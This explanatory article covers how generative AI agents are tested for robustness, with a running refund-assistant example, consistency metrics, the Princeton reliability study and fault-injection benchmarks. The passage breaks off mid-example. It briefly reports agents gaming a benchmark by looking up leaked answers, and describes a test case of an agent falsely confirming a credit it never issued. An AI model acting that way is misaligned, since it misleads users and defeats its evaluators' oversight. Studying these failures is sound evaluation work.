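# How generative AI systems are tested and monitored for robustness

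## What is tested, and why ordinary software tests are not enough

Robustness testing checks whether a generative AI system keeps working when its inputs, tools, users or surroundings differ from those its developers worked with when building it. Such a system consists of a model that produces text, code or images, and the prompts, software, tools and servers through which people use the model. Examples include chatbots, coding assistants and automated agents that answer customer-service messages. Developers test these systems on prepared tasks before release and keep checking samples of real conversations afterwards. Most of this work concerns ordinary variation and accidental faults, such as a misspelled product name or a database that responds too slowly. Deliberate attacks fall under security testing, which uses some of the same methods.

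### The parts of a generative AI system

An online shop might handle refunds with an AI agent, a generative AI system that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools. If a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for her money back, the agent has to verify who she is, look up the order, read the refund policy for that item, confirm that the order qualifies, pay back the right amount and send a reply. *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of language models that grade other models' work, sets out eight such rules for a refund agent. One forbids any claim in the final reply that the agent's look-ups do not support.

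The assistant is built around a language model, whose weights are billions of numbers set during training. A computer uses the weights and the text so far to calculate a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Sampling software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, while at higher values it sometimes picks another.

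Servers do this arithmetic, usually for many customers at once. Software called the harness sits between the servers and the customer. It supplies the model's instructions, manages its context (the text it receives at each step) and runs its tools. The harness opens every conversation with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions in which the shop might cap refunds at 100 dollars. Tools are functions that the model can request by name, such as one that looks up an order and one that pays a refund. The harness may also retrieve documents, such as the current refund policy, and add them to the context.

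A change to any of these parts can alter the answers, even if the shop itself has changed nothing. A cloud provider can put new weights behind an old model name, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) held the weights, prompts, sampling settings and hardware constant and changed only the inference engine, the program that runs a model on a server. In the worst case, one small reasoning model solved 78.5% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems under the reference engine and 61.9% under another. In 17 of the 20 pairings of model and benchmark, the gap between the best and worst engine was below six points, and some of the variation came from default settings that an engineer could correct.

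The evidence on how much the harness matters is mixed. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found that the same model's score on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, moved by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1 when they switched between four harnesses. But scores also vary between identical runs, and few studies allow for that. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models through three coding harnesses and repeated some runs without changing anything. On 45 hard programming tasks, switching harnesses flipped the result of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as rerunning with the same harness. They still found real effects in particular pairings of model and harness, with one harness trailing by 8 to 9 points with one model and leading by 14 with another. Even a single line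 of the system prompt can matter. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that an instruction to write shorter replies had lowered the quality of its coding assistant.

Tools and documents can cause failures even when every component appears sound. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure and presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The shop's equivalent would be last year's refund policy left in the document store. Pan, Hong and Xie conclude that test results hold only for the exact configuration tested, so a new prompt, model or tool means retesting whatever it affects.

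### Why identical requests get different answers

Sampling at a temperature above zero deliberately adds randomness to a model's output. Output often still varies at temperature zero, even though that setting should remove the randomness. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes an experiment in which one model received the same request, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City".

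The explanation begins with rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited count of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

Servers group requests from different people into batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. A customer's answer therefore depends very slightly on how busy the server is. The difference usually disappears, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one the model picks, and every later token then builds on different text. After Thinking Machines Lab made the order of the additions constant, all 1,000 answers matched. Doing this slows the system down. In a separate trial with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

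Caching can also change a model's output. Servers store intermediate results for the start of a conversation to avoid recomputing them at every step. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) describes a test on 80 multi-step tool-use tasks, run one request at a time at temperature zero. Repeated runs matched token for token without this reuse, but with it, one model's output differed from the recomputed version in 37.4% of tasks, and in 82.5% when its weights were compressed to four bits per number. Such a difference can be serious for an agent, because the changed token may be part of a tool call whose result affects everything that follows. It does not necessarily make the system worse on average. In a companion test on mathematics problems, some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable net change in accuracy.

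### Robustness, distribution shift, perturbation and regression

Robustness is how well a system keeps performing when conditions depart from normal. A robust car starts on freezing mornings as well as mild ones. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) distinguish robustness from consistency, the degree to which repeated runs under the same conditions give the same result. A car that starts on only nine mild mornings out of ten lacks consistency, regardless of how it performs in the cold.

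Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs developers used to build or test a system and those it receives in use. Suppose the shop prepares its assistant on messages from the spring. In January, the assistant gets messages from people who want to return Christmas presents and who, unlike the spring customers, did not place the order. The difference can be much subtler. GitHub, the code-hosting company, built a system to judge whether a suspicious string in a program is a real password or key. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes a model that writes a plausible explanation about the wrong string because that string has a more suspicious name than the neighbouring one it was supposed to judge. Test examples with only one obvious candidate would never expose that fault.

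A perturbation is a controlled change to an input or environment after which the task can still be solved. Rabanser and colleagues use three kinds: faults such as a tool timeout, harmless format changes such as a new date style, and rewordings such as "end my plan" in place of "cancel my subscription". The right result stays the same in all three. Other tests change the facts so that the right result changes too. In one variant of a customer-service task from *AGIBenchmark* (2026), the return window is 45 days instead of the ordinary version's 30, so one more item is refundable. In another, the first refund comes back marked "processing", and the agent has to check whether it went through. An assistant that handles the rewordings perfectly could still fail these tests by not adjusting to the changed facts.

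A regression is a loss of quality caused by a change to a system. The same change often improves something else, as when a phone update improves the camera but stops the alarm clock from sounding. *LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) gave customer-service agents a running record of the facts they had looked up and a check that blocks actions against company policy, without changing the model weights. With the model Kimi K2.5, the success rate rose from 57.5% to 70.6% on retail tasks but fell from 90.8% to 76.5% on telecom tasks, a drop that a team testing only retail would have missed.

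### Where exact-match tests fall short

An ordinary software test calls a function with a fixed input and compares the result with a stored value. If order 1234 cost $39.90, the refund function must return 39.90. *AgentAssay* (2026) identifies two assumptions behind this method: the same input always gives the same output, and a test either passes or fails. Neither assumption holds for agents. A single run may succeed or fail by chance, so the useful result is a success rate over many runs. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that PyTest and Unittest, two standard Python testing frameworks, have no built-in way to check varying outputs, sequences of actions or side effects on other systems.

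Exact comparison also rejects good answers. "We have returned $39.90 to your card" and "Your $39.90 refund is on its way" may serve the customer equally well, but a test that expects the exact wording of one fails the other. Numerical answers can be wrongly rejected too. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, where the grading program rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991…. The score was 95% after fixes to the grading and to ambiguous tasks, and with a less restrictive harness. The post also advises against requiring tool calls in a fixed order, since agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not foresee.

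The opposite mistake is harder to catch, because a wrong answer usually raises no error message. A conventional program that cannot find an order returns an error code, which an engineer sees in the log. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, use the term silent failures for cases in which a system stays online and returns technically valid responses while its quality declines. A refund agent can easily fail this way. In one task from *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a user asks the agent to issue a goodwill credit and confirm it to the customer, but none of the agent's tools can issue credits. If the agent sends the confirmation anyway, it is false, but the software raises no error. A correctly formatted refund request can likewise send money to a card that the policy does not allow.

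Checking the form of an output does not show whether the task was done correctly. Zhang and colleagues examined a data-collection benchmark whose grading program checked the submission's layout and the agent's own account of its work. A set of invented records scored 0.987, the same as the correct set. The refund assistant can be tested by checking whether the refund exists in the shop's database, which Anthropic calls the outcome, regardless of what the assistant wrote in its reply. Ordinary software tests remain useful for this check and for testing the refund function itself.

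### The refund assistant from development to full use

During development, engineers write the system prompt, connect the tools and try out conversations by hand. These trials catch obvious faults, because these show up in almost any conversation. For example, the assistant may lack a tool it needs, apply the electronics policy to a pair of shoes, or pay a customer before verifying their identity.

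The next step is offline evaluation, which tests the system on a prepared set of tasks without real users. Anthropic gives the example of an agent handling a frustrated customer who wants a refund. Software checks that the ticket is resolved, that the refund went through and did not exceed 100 dollars, that the agent verified the customer's identity, and that the conversation took no more than ten turns. A language model then judges whether the replies showed empathy and explained the result clearly. Anthropic considers 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures a good start. Repeated runs can reveal an assistant that follows the policy only some of the time, and comparison with earlier results can reveal regressions. GitHub reruns its offline evaluation after every meaningful change to the prompt, the model, the input or the surrounding logic, and changes one major thing at a time so that it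 can tell what caused a difference. Its password-checking system cut false alarms by 95% on the offline data. The team took that only as grounds for an online experiment, because the prepared data could not cover every situation in real use.

In a limited release, a small share of real customers use the assistant. They paste in half an order number, ask about two parcels at once, or change their minds after the refund has gone out. Some take "we will look into it" as a promise of money. The assistant also now uses the real payment service, which has delays, and if it tries again after a slow response, it may pay twice. A limited release tends to reveal distribution shift that did not show up in the offline tasks, if somebody reads the conversations.

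Once the assistant is in full use, rare cases come up and conditions change over time. The shop revises its policy but overlooks one copy of the old document. A supplier renames a field in the order database, or the model's provider updates the weights. Heavy holiday traffic slows the tools. The assistant may have passed its tests before any of these conditions existed.

### Whether it can fail, how often, and whether anyone would notice

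Suppose that in one conversation out of 500, the assistant confuses two customers with similar names and refunds the wrong one. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* includes a task with two look-alike accounts. A single failed run on such a task proves that the mistake is possible, but it can't be used to estimate how often the mistake happens, because the test's designers included the look-alike accounts on purpose.

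Measuring how often a mistake occurs requires a large sample that resembles real use. If the shop's assistant sends a refund to the wrong person in 0.2% of conversations, the chance that 100 randomly chosen conversations contain no such mistake is 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 82%. At 10,000 conversations a day, the same assistant would send about 20 refunds to the wrong person each day.

Even frequent errors can go unnoticed. The payment tool records 20 successful refunds. Customers still waiting for their money may complain after a week or two, while those who received it by mistake have little reason to write in. The shop could find the errors sooner by comparing each refund with the account that placed the order, but only if someone had thought to set up that comparison.

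## Repeated runs and altered inputs

Developers can estimate how dependable a generative AI system is by running the same tasks several times, then rewording them and running them again. The team behind the refund assistant might start with 100 customer requests whose correct refunds it already knows. It runs each request five times, restoring the order database to the same state before every run, and records each success or failure. It then rewords each request five ways, runs those versions too, and compares the results. The team needs the repeated runs of the original requests because an assistant that fails a reworded request might have failed the original on another try.

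Rewording a task can accidentally make it easier. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University had GPT-4o rewrite each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. One of their sample questions asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One rewritten version ends in "latest census pls" but still requires the agent to work out the country and the capital. Another asks for the population of Paris, which removes both steps. Easier versions like this can raise the score and hide the agent's trouble with other rewordings. The Princeton team filtered out versions shorter than ten characters, but a length limit cannot detect a change in difficulty, so a person should read the versions before the test begins.

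### Scoring the runs

For each task, let p be the share of runs that succeed. Outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²

If the assistant handles a request correctly in four runs out of five, p is 0.8 and the task scores 0.6², or 0.36. Five successes score 1, and so do five failures, because the formula measures only whether the runs agree. A consistency score therefore needs an accuracy figure beside it. The score also depends on the number of runs, so scores from studies with different numbers of runs are not directly comparable. An assistant that succeeds at random half the time would score close to 0 over very many runs, but it averages 0.2 over five runs because chance alone produces some splits of four to one or five to nothing.

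This formula replaced a faulty one. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website for the study's results, the original formula gave zero to every task with mixed outcomes, so a task with four successes in five runs scored the same as one with three. Four readers reported the mistake. *New Paper*, a blog post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, was published before the correction, so its range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency no longer holds.

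The score for rewording is a ratio:

robustness = accuracy on the altered tasks ÷ accuracy on the original tasks, capped at 1

An assistant that solves 80% of the original requests and 68% of the reworded ones scores 0.85, the second rate divided by the first. This ratio lets teams compare strong and weak systems, since each is measured against its own result on the original requests. But it can hide changes that cancel out. If rewording makes the assistant fail ten tasks it had solved and solve ten it had failed, the ratio is 1, even though a fifth of the results in a 100-task test changed. Teams that keep the result of each task can see both kinds of change.

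A third score is the chance that all k runs succeed, which is p^k for a task with success rate p. An assistant that gets a request right nine times in ten has about a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of getting it right eight times in a row. Its chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries is almost 100%, so a developer who counts the best of eight attempts will report a much higher number. τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, introduced the stricter score under the name pass^k, and Pan and colleagues recommend that developers report it for AI systems in general.

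Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, point out that analysts must compute the score for each task before averaging across tasks. Suppose an assistant always succeeds on nine tasks and always fails on a tenth. Its average success rate is 0.9, and its chance of eight straight successes on a randomly chosen task is also 0.9. Raising the average to the eighth power gives 0.43, which would instead describe an assistant with a 0.9 chance of success in each run of every task. A shop would handle the two assistants differently, because the first needs a repair for only one kind of request, while the second might fail on any request.

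Raising the observed success rate to the power k also gives too high an estimate on average when there are few runs. A better estimate is the share of all possible groups of k recorded runs that contain no failures. For example, five runs contain ten different groups of three. If four of the five runs succeeded, four of those ten groups contain only successes, so the estimate is 0.40, while 0.8³ is about 0.51.

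| Successes in five runs | Outcome consistency | Three straight successes, as p³ | Three straight successes, by counting groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

### More runs do not replace more tasks

A team that runs 20 tasks 20 times each has 400 results, but it still knows about only 20 tasks. For M tasks with N runs each, Milletarì and Kundu split the uncertainty of the average success rate into two parts:

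variance = (variation between tasks ÷ M) + (variation between runs of a task ÷ MN)

Extra runs shrink only the second part. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs, the correct standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the true value) was 0.073. Treating all 400 results as separate tasks gave 0.025, which made the estimate look almost three times as precise as it was. The formula also assumes that the tasks are a random sample of the work in question. If the shop's 100 requests include no gift returns, repeating them won't show how well the system handles gift returns.

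Repeated runs are most useful for finding the tasks on which a system's results vary. In *AgentLens* (2026), a study of coding agents, five runs of one configuration looked stable on average, with a mean quality score of 67.3 out of 100 and a standard deviation of only 0.9. But of the 32 test points, 15 passed every time, one failed every time, and the other 16 varied between runs.

Averages can also hide changes from one version to the next. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model with a further-trained version of itself on 104 banking-support tasks, and the average success rate rose from 48% to 62%. The observed rate rose on 69 tasks and fell on 28, though fewer than half of the 104 tasks changed by more than chance would readily explain. Across all five business settings they tested, the two versions solved nearly the same share of tasks at least once in 20 attempts. The extra training seems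 mainly to have made the model succeed more often on tasks it could already solve.

### The Princeton study

Earlier researchers had shown that language models can be sensitive to wording, but they mostly studied this separately from other kinds of unreliability. Rabanser and colleagues measured them together, using categories borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and combine several facts. They used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, in which a simulated customer asks for things like a refund or a changed booking. Every agent ran each task five times and also received five rewordings of it. After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence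 from 0 to 100.

The study uses twelve metrics in four groups:

| Group | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much accuracy remains after tool faults, changes of data format, and rewording |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a combined error called the Brier score |
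| Safety | How many tasks involve no broken rule, and how serious the violations are |

The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of the first three groups. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage in the remaining 1%.

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of model releases, but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models before them. Outcome consistency on the tracker ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. The agent with the lowest score was 50% accurate. The least accurate agent, at 17%, scored 0.80, because an agent that fails nearly every task has little opportunity to be inconsistent. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so.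 Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a task and so varies more between attempts. Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit.

The robustness ratio for reworded tasks ranges from 0.76 to 0.96 on the tracker, so the most sensitive agent lost about a quarter of its accuracy when requests were reworded in the style of a hurried user. Simulated tool faults reduced most agents' accuracy less. Rewording had little effect on most of the leading models on τ-bench, but it sharply reduced the accuracy of several on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the difference to how much freedom each benchmark allows. An airline agent has a limited set of tools and few valid ways to change a booking, while an agent that slightly misreads a research question may start with the wrong web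 search and build every later step on it.

The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy deserves some caution, because reliability scores had less room to rise. All 15 agents score between 0.84 and 0.99 on the robustness group, which makes up a third of the total, so that third could not have risen much. The tracker's top-ranked agent has an accuracy of 75% and a reliability of 0.87, against 17% and 0.69 for the agent in last place. The top agent's reliability is therefore 0.13 short of a perfect score, less than half the last-place agent's shortfall of 0.31. In their blog post, Rabanser and colleagues concede that reliability may be improving quickly even if accuracy is improving faster, and that a straight-line projection would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They doubt this projection because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as the one from 90% to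 99%.

Newer measurements still find a lot of variation between runs. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, examined five runs per task by five agents on Terminal-Bench, where agents work in a computer's command line. The agents passed 180 tasks on the first run but failed at least one of the other runs on 68 of them. Claude Fable 5.1 did so on 21 of the 43 tasks it passed first time. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), an agent built on GLM-5.3-Flash solved 54% of 48 analytical tasks in at least one of three attempts, but only 31% in all three.

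Estimates of how much a model's results vary between repeated runs also vary. When Sediqin and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 professional tasks, its grade (pass, partial credit or fail) varied on 25% of them. In a separate round of five runs on 50 of the same tasks, with the same settings, the grade varied on 46%.

A stronger model can be more consistent across repeated runs. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) compares two models, Luna and the stronger Sol, at diagnosing faults in software systems, with three runs per case. Luna solved 32–36% of cases in some runs but not all, compared with 7–8% for Sol. The share solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher with Sol, so Sol's main advantage was consistency. This result covers only one pair of models and one kind of work, and *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) reports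 that larger models were not necessarily more reliable under stress in another test, ReliabilityBench. A team choosing a model can't infer consistency from its size or average score and has to test it with repeated runs.

### When the answer key is wrong

The airline part of τ-bench originally had 50 tasks. In 2025, Cuadron and colleagues found that 24 of them contained errors, such as a wrong expected result or an ambiguous instruction. Rabanser and colleagues therefore kept only the other 26, but also ran the full set for comparison.

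A wrong answer key distorts each score differently. Suppose the key lists a refund as the correct outcome, but the airline's policy forbids it and an agent correctly refuses it in all five runs. The grading program records five failures, so accuracy falls. Outcome consistency for the task is a perfect 1, because the five results agree. The robustness ratio may hardly change, because the agent is also marked as failing the reworded versions. Predictability is distorted most. If the agent is 95% confident in its refusal, the squared error is 0.05², or 0.0025, with a correct key and 0.95², or about 0.9, with the wrong one, so a well-founded judgement is scored as severe overconfidence.

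An ambiguous instruction can instead lower consistency. The agent may follow one reasonable reading in three runs and another in two, when only one matches the answer key. The results on the full and corrected sets fit this explanation. Accuracy rose considerably on the 26 clean tasks and predictability improved for almost every agent, but consistency and robustness showed no regular pattern.

Answers can also leak to the agent. A Princeton team found that its GAIA harness had stored the correct answers in a folder the agent could open, and that file paths contained the benchmark's name. In many cases, agents had gone directly to a website with a copy of the answers. An agent that looks up the answers will score high on accuracy and consistency, but neither score will show how well it can do the tasks. The team closed all three routes before producing its final results. It also added a missing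 software component whose absence had made agents fail every task with a spreadsheet, which would have looked like a consistent weakness of the models.

Other benchmarks besides GAIA and τ-bench have had such errors. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), which covers automated checks for them, cites corrected editions of several, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. A team with its own test set can start by checking the tasks that an otherwise strong system fails in every run, since those are the most likely to have a wrong answer key.

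### Objections to the Princeton results

Rabanser and colleagues raise most of the objections to their study themselves. The two benchmarks they used cover a small part of what agents do, and they tried only one harness on each. The second limit is serious because τ-bench scores varied widely between harnesses in the test by Zhang, Motaali and colleagues. The Princeton team describes its framework as a starting point and plans to test widely used harnesses such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Until it does, the results describe only the pairings of model and harness it has tested.

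The team also set the temperature to zero. Many products use a higher setting, so the study may overestimate how consistent agents are in practice, which strengthens its finding of low consistency. However, comparisons between models are harder because reasoning models do not let users choose the temperature and ran on their providers' default settings.

The combined score is the most debatable part. Three agents on the tracker have the same overall reliability, 0.84, but their outcome consistency is 0.69, 0.71 and 0.81. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of metrics is partly subjective, but say they fixed the list before running any experiments so that the results could not influence it. They advise users to look at the individual metrics that matter to them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a proposal for testing agents in finance, adopts many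 of the same measurements but rejects a combined score. Under this proposal, testers set a minimum for each metric before the runs begin. This approach is better for the refund assistant, because steady running costs do not make up for inconsistent decisions on the same refund request.

A more basic objection is that reliability needs no separate measurement, because a model that is accurate enough will also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this is true of a perfect model. But two agents with 90% accuracy can differ greatly. If one always fails on the same tenth of requests, the shop can send those to a person, but it can't do this if the failures are scattered at random. The disagreement is over how accurate a model must be before random failures become tolerable. For agents that act alone where mistakes are serious, the team puts the threshold between 99.9% and 99.999% and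 doubts that current methods are on course to reach it.

Consistency is not always desirable, either. For example, a brainstorming assistant that offers the same five ideas every time is not very useful. The team says users can leave out any metric that conflicts with their system's purpose.

### Speech and photographs

A spoken request can vary in more ways than a written one while the task stays the same. The refund request might come by phone, from a customer with an unfamiliar accent standing beside a busy road. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) turned 278 τ-bench tasks into simulated phone calls. A language model wrote the customer's lines and a speech program read them aloud. In the clean condition, callers had American accents and did not interrupt, and there was no background noise. The realistic condition added varied accents, traffic or chatter, gaps in the signal,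 coughs, interruptions and remarks to other people in the room.

GPT-5 solved 85% of the tasks as text. Voice models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, released between December 2025 and February 2026, solved 31% to 51% in the clean condition and 26% to 38% in the realistic one. Most of the drop therefore came with the switch from text to speech, before any noise was added. The most common obstacle was checking the caller's identity. Agents misheard names and email addresses even when callers spelled them out, and then could not help those callers further. Two reviewers examined 91 failed calls from two groups of tasks. They attributed 79% of the failures in one group and 90% in the other to the agent, and the rest to the simulated caller.

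To separate the causes, Ray and colleagues added one difficulty at a time to the retail tasks:

| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 45% | 71% | 48% |
| Noise only | 40% | 67% | 46% |
| Accents only | 44% | 60% | 30% |
| Interruptions and other turn-taking | 33% | 57% | 52% |
| Everything together | 30% | 45% | 39% |

Accents barely affected Google's model, which had a robustness ratio of 0.98, but they reduced the ratio for xAI's model to 0.62. An average over the three would have hidden this problem, which affects only some callers. xAI's model also did better with every difficulty combined than with accents alone, and better with interruptions than without them. Noise and interruptions are unlikely to help a model understand accents, and with only 114 retail tasks, chance probably explains part of the difference. Ray and colleagues treat the accent results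 as indicative because the accents were synthetic. Recordings of real speakers would be a stronger test. All the calls were in English, but *τ-Multilingual* (2026) includes spoken tasks in six languages.

The same method works for images. If the shop asks for a photograph of the broken kettle, its engineers can collect pictures that the assistant already judges correctly, then blur, darken or compress them in several steps and record when it starts to misjudge them. Someone has to check first whether the crack is still visible in each altered picture. If it isn't, the assistant should ask for a better photograph, because approving the refund would be a guess.

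## Simulated faults in tools and surroundings

Even when the customer's message is clear, the refund assistant can fail because a tool is slow or unavailable or a document is wrong. Developers test for this with fault injection, which means deliberately causing these faults in a test environment and recording how the system responds.

### How a test environment imitates a fault

For a fault-injection test, engineers connect the harness to simulated tools and put a small program between the two. Most calls go through unchanged, but on chosen calls the program returns an error or alters the reply. Engineers can also edit the instructions and documents that the agent reads before it starts. For the refund assistant, the tests might look like this:

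| Real obstacle | How the test imitates it | A sound response |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | The order look-up returns an error instead of the order | Wait and try again |
| Refused call | The payment tool rejects the assistant's credentials | Pass the case to a person |
| Stale data | The look-up shows last week's delivery status | Compare it with the parcel's tracking record |
| Partial data | The reply lists two of the three items in the order | See that the prices do not add up to the total, and look again |
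| Renamed field | "Amount" becomes "total value" | Read the new field |
| Missing instruction | The refund limit disappears from the system prompt | Look it up in the policy |
| Irrelevant material | The context includes an old conversation about another parcel | Ignore it |

Some faults are announced, as when a tool times out and the agent receives an error message, while others are silent. Stale data, for example, arrives in the right format with nothing to mark it as wrong. Faults also differ in how long they last. Trying again solves a temporary fault, but a permanent one requires another tool or a person.

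The tester also has to decide whether a failed call takes effect. *BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a test framework from Amazon, uses six announced faults and three silent ones. The announced faults stop the tool from running at all, while the silent faults let it run normally and alter only the reply. A test built this way can't expose double payments, which happen when a payment goes through but the call times out, and the agent tries again.

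Random faults are easy to add to an existing benchmark, but two agents may then face different obstacles. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) avoids this in its benchmark, ToolMaze, by fixing in advance where each task goes wrong and what false reply or error the agent receives. If several tools can do the same job, the fault attaches to whichever one the agent tries first, so every agent encounters it.

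### Checking that the task can still be solved

When testers simulate a fault, someone has to confirm that the assistant can still reach the right result. If a tester removes the order number from every place the assistant can look, and the customer doesn't know it either, the assistant will fail to issue the refund however robust it is.

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) checks the changes with a language model that did not help write them. The model checks that each change affects only one source of information, that the goal and the right answer stay the same, that the agent can still reach the answer, and that the test still runs. A change that fails any check goes back for another attempt. If a change removes a necessary fact, the agent may have to ask for it, so the testers set up a simulated user who supplies the fact when asked.

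Chen and colleagues control which kind of recovery a task needs. In some tasks the original tool still works and the agent only has to persist. In others they block one tool for the whole task, and the agent has to switch to an equivalent. In a third kind every route is blocked, and the agent should stop and pass the case on. The grading programs they inherited give no credit for stopping, so they used these tasks for training and left them out of the scored tests. ToolMaze does count a correct stop as a recovery.

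An audit in *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) shows why people should check a sample too. A person examined 60 tasks in which part of a tool's reply was missing and judged whether the answer could still be worked out, at least partly, from what was left. This was possible for all 20 lightly altered tasks, 14 of the 20 moderately altered ones and 7 of the 20 heavily altered ones. The models' results show a similar drop, with at least one of the seven models solving just 1 of 48 heavily altered tasks, compared with 23 of 48 lightly altered ones. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the failures do not come from systematically unsolvable tasks. That is convincing for the light changes, but much less so for the heavy ones, because in many of those the best an agent could do was report that information was missing, while the benchmark expected the original answer.

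### AgentPerturb: four targets and three types of change

Xu and colleagues altered four things an agent reads: the user's request, the written procedure for the task, the context from earlier conversation, and the tool descriptions. They changed each in three ways, by removing something necessary, adding something irrelevant or making something incorrect, which gives twelve kinds of change. For the refund assistant, an incorrect procedure might place payment before the customer's identity check, and redundant tool information might include a refund tool that doesn't exist.

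The study covered ten models and 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents contains work from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, with partial credit for partly correct results. Toolathlon contains long tasks across ordinary software applications, each scored as solved or failed. Every model attempted each task once unaltered and once with each of the twelve changes, for a total of 25 clean runs and 300 altered runs per model on each benchmark. The loss is the fall in score divided by the clean score, so a loss of 20% corresponds to a robustness ratio of 0.8.

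| Model | APEX-Agents, clean → altered | Loss | Toolathlon, clean → altered | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 → 80.6 | 5.7% | 34.0 → 29.7 | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 → 68.2 | 15.8% | 32.0 → 28.3 | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 → 80.3 | 4.4% | 32.0 → 24.1 | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 → 47.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 → 21.4 | 23.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 → 39.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 → 23.0 | 28.1% |
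| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.0 → 58.4 | 14.1% | 24.0 → 16.4 | 31.7% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 → 54.1 | 15.5% | 16.0 → 8.3 | 48.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 → 36.4 | 43.1% | 12.0 → 7.1 | 40.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 → 52.3 | 27.4% | 16.0 → 7.1 | 55.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 → 33.3 | 40.5% | 24.0 → 18.7 | 22.1% |
| Average | 70.3 → 55.0 | 21.8% | 25.0 → 18.4 | 26.4% |

Every model's score fell on both benchmarks, but the clean score did not reliably predict the size of the loss. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest clean score on APEX-Agents and the largest loss. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both had clean scores of 64.0, but Qwen3.8-Max lost almost three times as much. A model's loss on one benchmark also did not predict its loss on the other. Kimi-K3's score barely changed on APEX-Agents but fell by more than a quarter on Toolathlon. The three most capable models by a general index lost less than half as much as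 the others on average, though with ten models the overall link between capability and robustness could be due to chance.

The most damaging change also depended on the kind of work. Among the five models with detailed results on both benchmarks, faulty procedures and irrelevant material did the most harm on APEX-Agents, while removing information from the user's request did by far the most harm on Toolathlon. A team therefore can't assume that the most damaging fault in a published ranking is the one its own system handles worst.

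One APEX-Agents task shows how a small omission leads to a wrong answer. The agent has to calculate how much value a company gains by buying another. The buyer's value is 17.1 times its yearly earnings, and it is paying 4.5 times the earnings of the other company, which earns 466 million dollars a year:

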